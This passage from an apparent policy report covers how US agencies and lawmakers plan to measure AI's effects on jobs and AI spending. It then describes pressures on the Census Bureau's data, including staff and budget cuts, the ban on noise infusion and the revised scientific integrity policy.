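The Census Bureau plans to add questions on total employment and new employees to the regular BTOS form, which would let it track those effects more often. According to Learn Laws, only businesses that report using AI would get the questions, and the bureau is considering publishing its AI supplement results more than once a year. About 5,000 AI users answer each round, so if 2 percent of them reported cutting jobs, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, and the bureau could spot a doubling of that share within weeks.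 The question on new employees might also pick up some of the missing hiring, depending on its wording. But firms that don't use AI and lose business to rivals that do would still not get either question.

The bureau may also fill the gap in data on AI spending. In October 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed that the Annual Integrated Economic Survey ask firms for their total spending on AI software and services. It also objected to the bureau's plan to drop a question about software investment. Without that question, nobody could tell whether firms were buying AI in addition to other software or instead of it. The foundation acknowledged that AI would become harder to separate from software as vendors built it into existing products, and suggested testing more detailed questions first. Goldschlag later described a planned question on AI expenses, which suggests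 that the bureau accepted at least the main idea.

Some lawmakers want employers to report AI's effects directly. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, announced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI. According to the law blog Workplace Privacy Report, the reports would also cover hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled, so they could include some of the jobs that BTOS misses. The requirement would apply first to publicly traded companies and later to some private ones. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill. In the summer of 2026, a bipartisan pair of senators was still pushing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

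States have moved faster, and Giella reports that three now make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs. In June 2026, New York's legislature approved a broader bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August, supporters were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). If New York resembles the country as a whole, the bill would cover about 5 percent of firms but almost three-quarters of jobs.

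All these reporting rules assume that an employer can tell which layoffs AI caused. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills, questions whether anyone can do this reliably. Suppose a bank installs an AI system, loses a large client and merges two offices in the same year, then cuts 40 jobs. Its managers may not know how many of those jobs would have survived without AI. If reporting AI layoffs brings bad publicity, they also have a reason to give a low number.

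Some policies can work without any AI statistics. Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October 2026 that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26 (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The sponsors are worried about AI, but the benefits would depend on the unemployment rate, whatever had caused it. However, the bill wouldn't respond to job losses confined to a small group, such as young programmers, because those losses would hardly affect the national rate.

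### Budgets and staff

Statistical agencies need staff to produce better statistics. The American Statistical Association estimated in 2025 that the Census Bureau had lost 15 percent of its staff since fiscal year 2024. The administration's 2026 budget request would have raised funding for periodic censuses and programs, which include the 2030 population count. But it would have cut the account for current surveys from $329 million to $289 million, a 14 percent cut after inflation.

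BTOS may be fairly safe, because an online survey with little editing is cheap to run. The work needed to check its accuracy looks more vulnerable, because telephoning nonrespondents, testing different wordings on split samples and linking answers to payroll records all take skilled staff. The Commerce Department also ended four of the bureau's advisory committees in March 2025, including those on economic statistics and scientific methods. Outside experts on such committees could have asked to see a test before the bureau changed its AI question.

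The same budget request proposed moving the Bureau of Labor Statistics into the Commerce Department, alongside the Census Bureau. The move might make it easier to match AI survey answers with employment data, but it would also put more of the country's economic statistics under a single political appointee. The association already considered the Census Bureau's legal independence weak, because the law gives most critical decisions to the commerce secretary rather than the bureau's director.

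### The ban on statistical noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department banned noise infusion, a method the Census Bureau uses to protect privacy by making small random changes to data before publication. If a county has only two software firms and the bureau publishes their combined payroll, each firm can subtract its own payroll to find the other's. Adding noise to the total prevents this. Without noise, the bureau has to combine the county with others, round the figures heavily or publish nothing.

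*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick) summarizes how the bureau's leaders explained the order in August. The leaders said noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain, which could damage public trust. They described the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality as a policy choice, and said accuracy now came first.

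Critics at the same meeting replied that the department may set priorities but should let experts choose the method. They also objected that the order had bypassed the usual public comment and expert review. Jarosz and colleagues expect less detailed data, especially for small areas. They also say the bureau's leaders offered anecdotes but no solid evidence that noise had damaged trust.

The order should have little effect on the national AI adoption rate, which combines too many answers for anyone to work out a single firm's response. The order applies to experimental products such as BTOS, so it could limit the detail available by state and industry. The bureau already withholds many state-level figures, and it can no longer publish them with noise added instead. Working papers are exempt, so researchers could still publish more detailed results, though less regularly.

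The greater risk is to the other data that AI research needs. The bureau's records linking workers to employers are the closest American equivalent of the Danish registers, and its agreements with 12 states require it to add noise to products based on those records. The agreements remain in force, but the bureau may have to renegotiate them. It also expects to publish less from County Business Patterns, its counts of businesses and jobs by place and industry. Researchers could use those counts to reweight private data on AI, such as Ramp's, to better represent the local economy.

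### The scientific integrity policy

The Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy on August 19, 2026, without announcing it. According to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, the 2025 version prohibited interference in data collection and analysis without a scientific reason. It also aimed to ensure that nobody suppressed, delayed or altered findings for political purposes. The new version omits both provisions. The department gave no public reason and didn't respond to NPR's questions.

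Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the change removes the protections against political interference. Robert Santos, a former director, pointed to its timing. The day before the revision, the bureau had published a report on noncitizen voting that named no authors and, according to Santos, did not involve the bureau's career experts. A separate federal rule still requires statistical agencies to produce impartial data, free from undue influence.

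The administration that promotes AI also controls the department that measures its adoption, and it has already changed the survey's wording by executive order. None of the critics NPR quotes claims that officials have tampered with AI statistics, but officials could mislead people without falsifying a result, by delaying a release, stopping a supplement or dropping the question about job losses. A false adoption rate would be fairly easy to spot, because private surveys and payment data would show a different trend. Dropping a question would do more lasting damage, since no private survey reaches nearly as many small firms.
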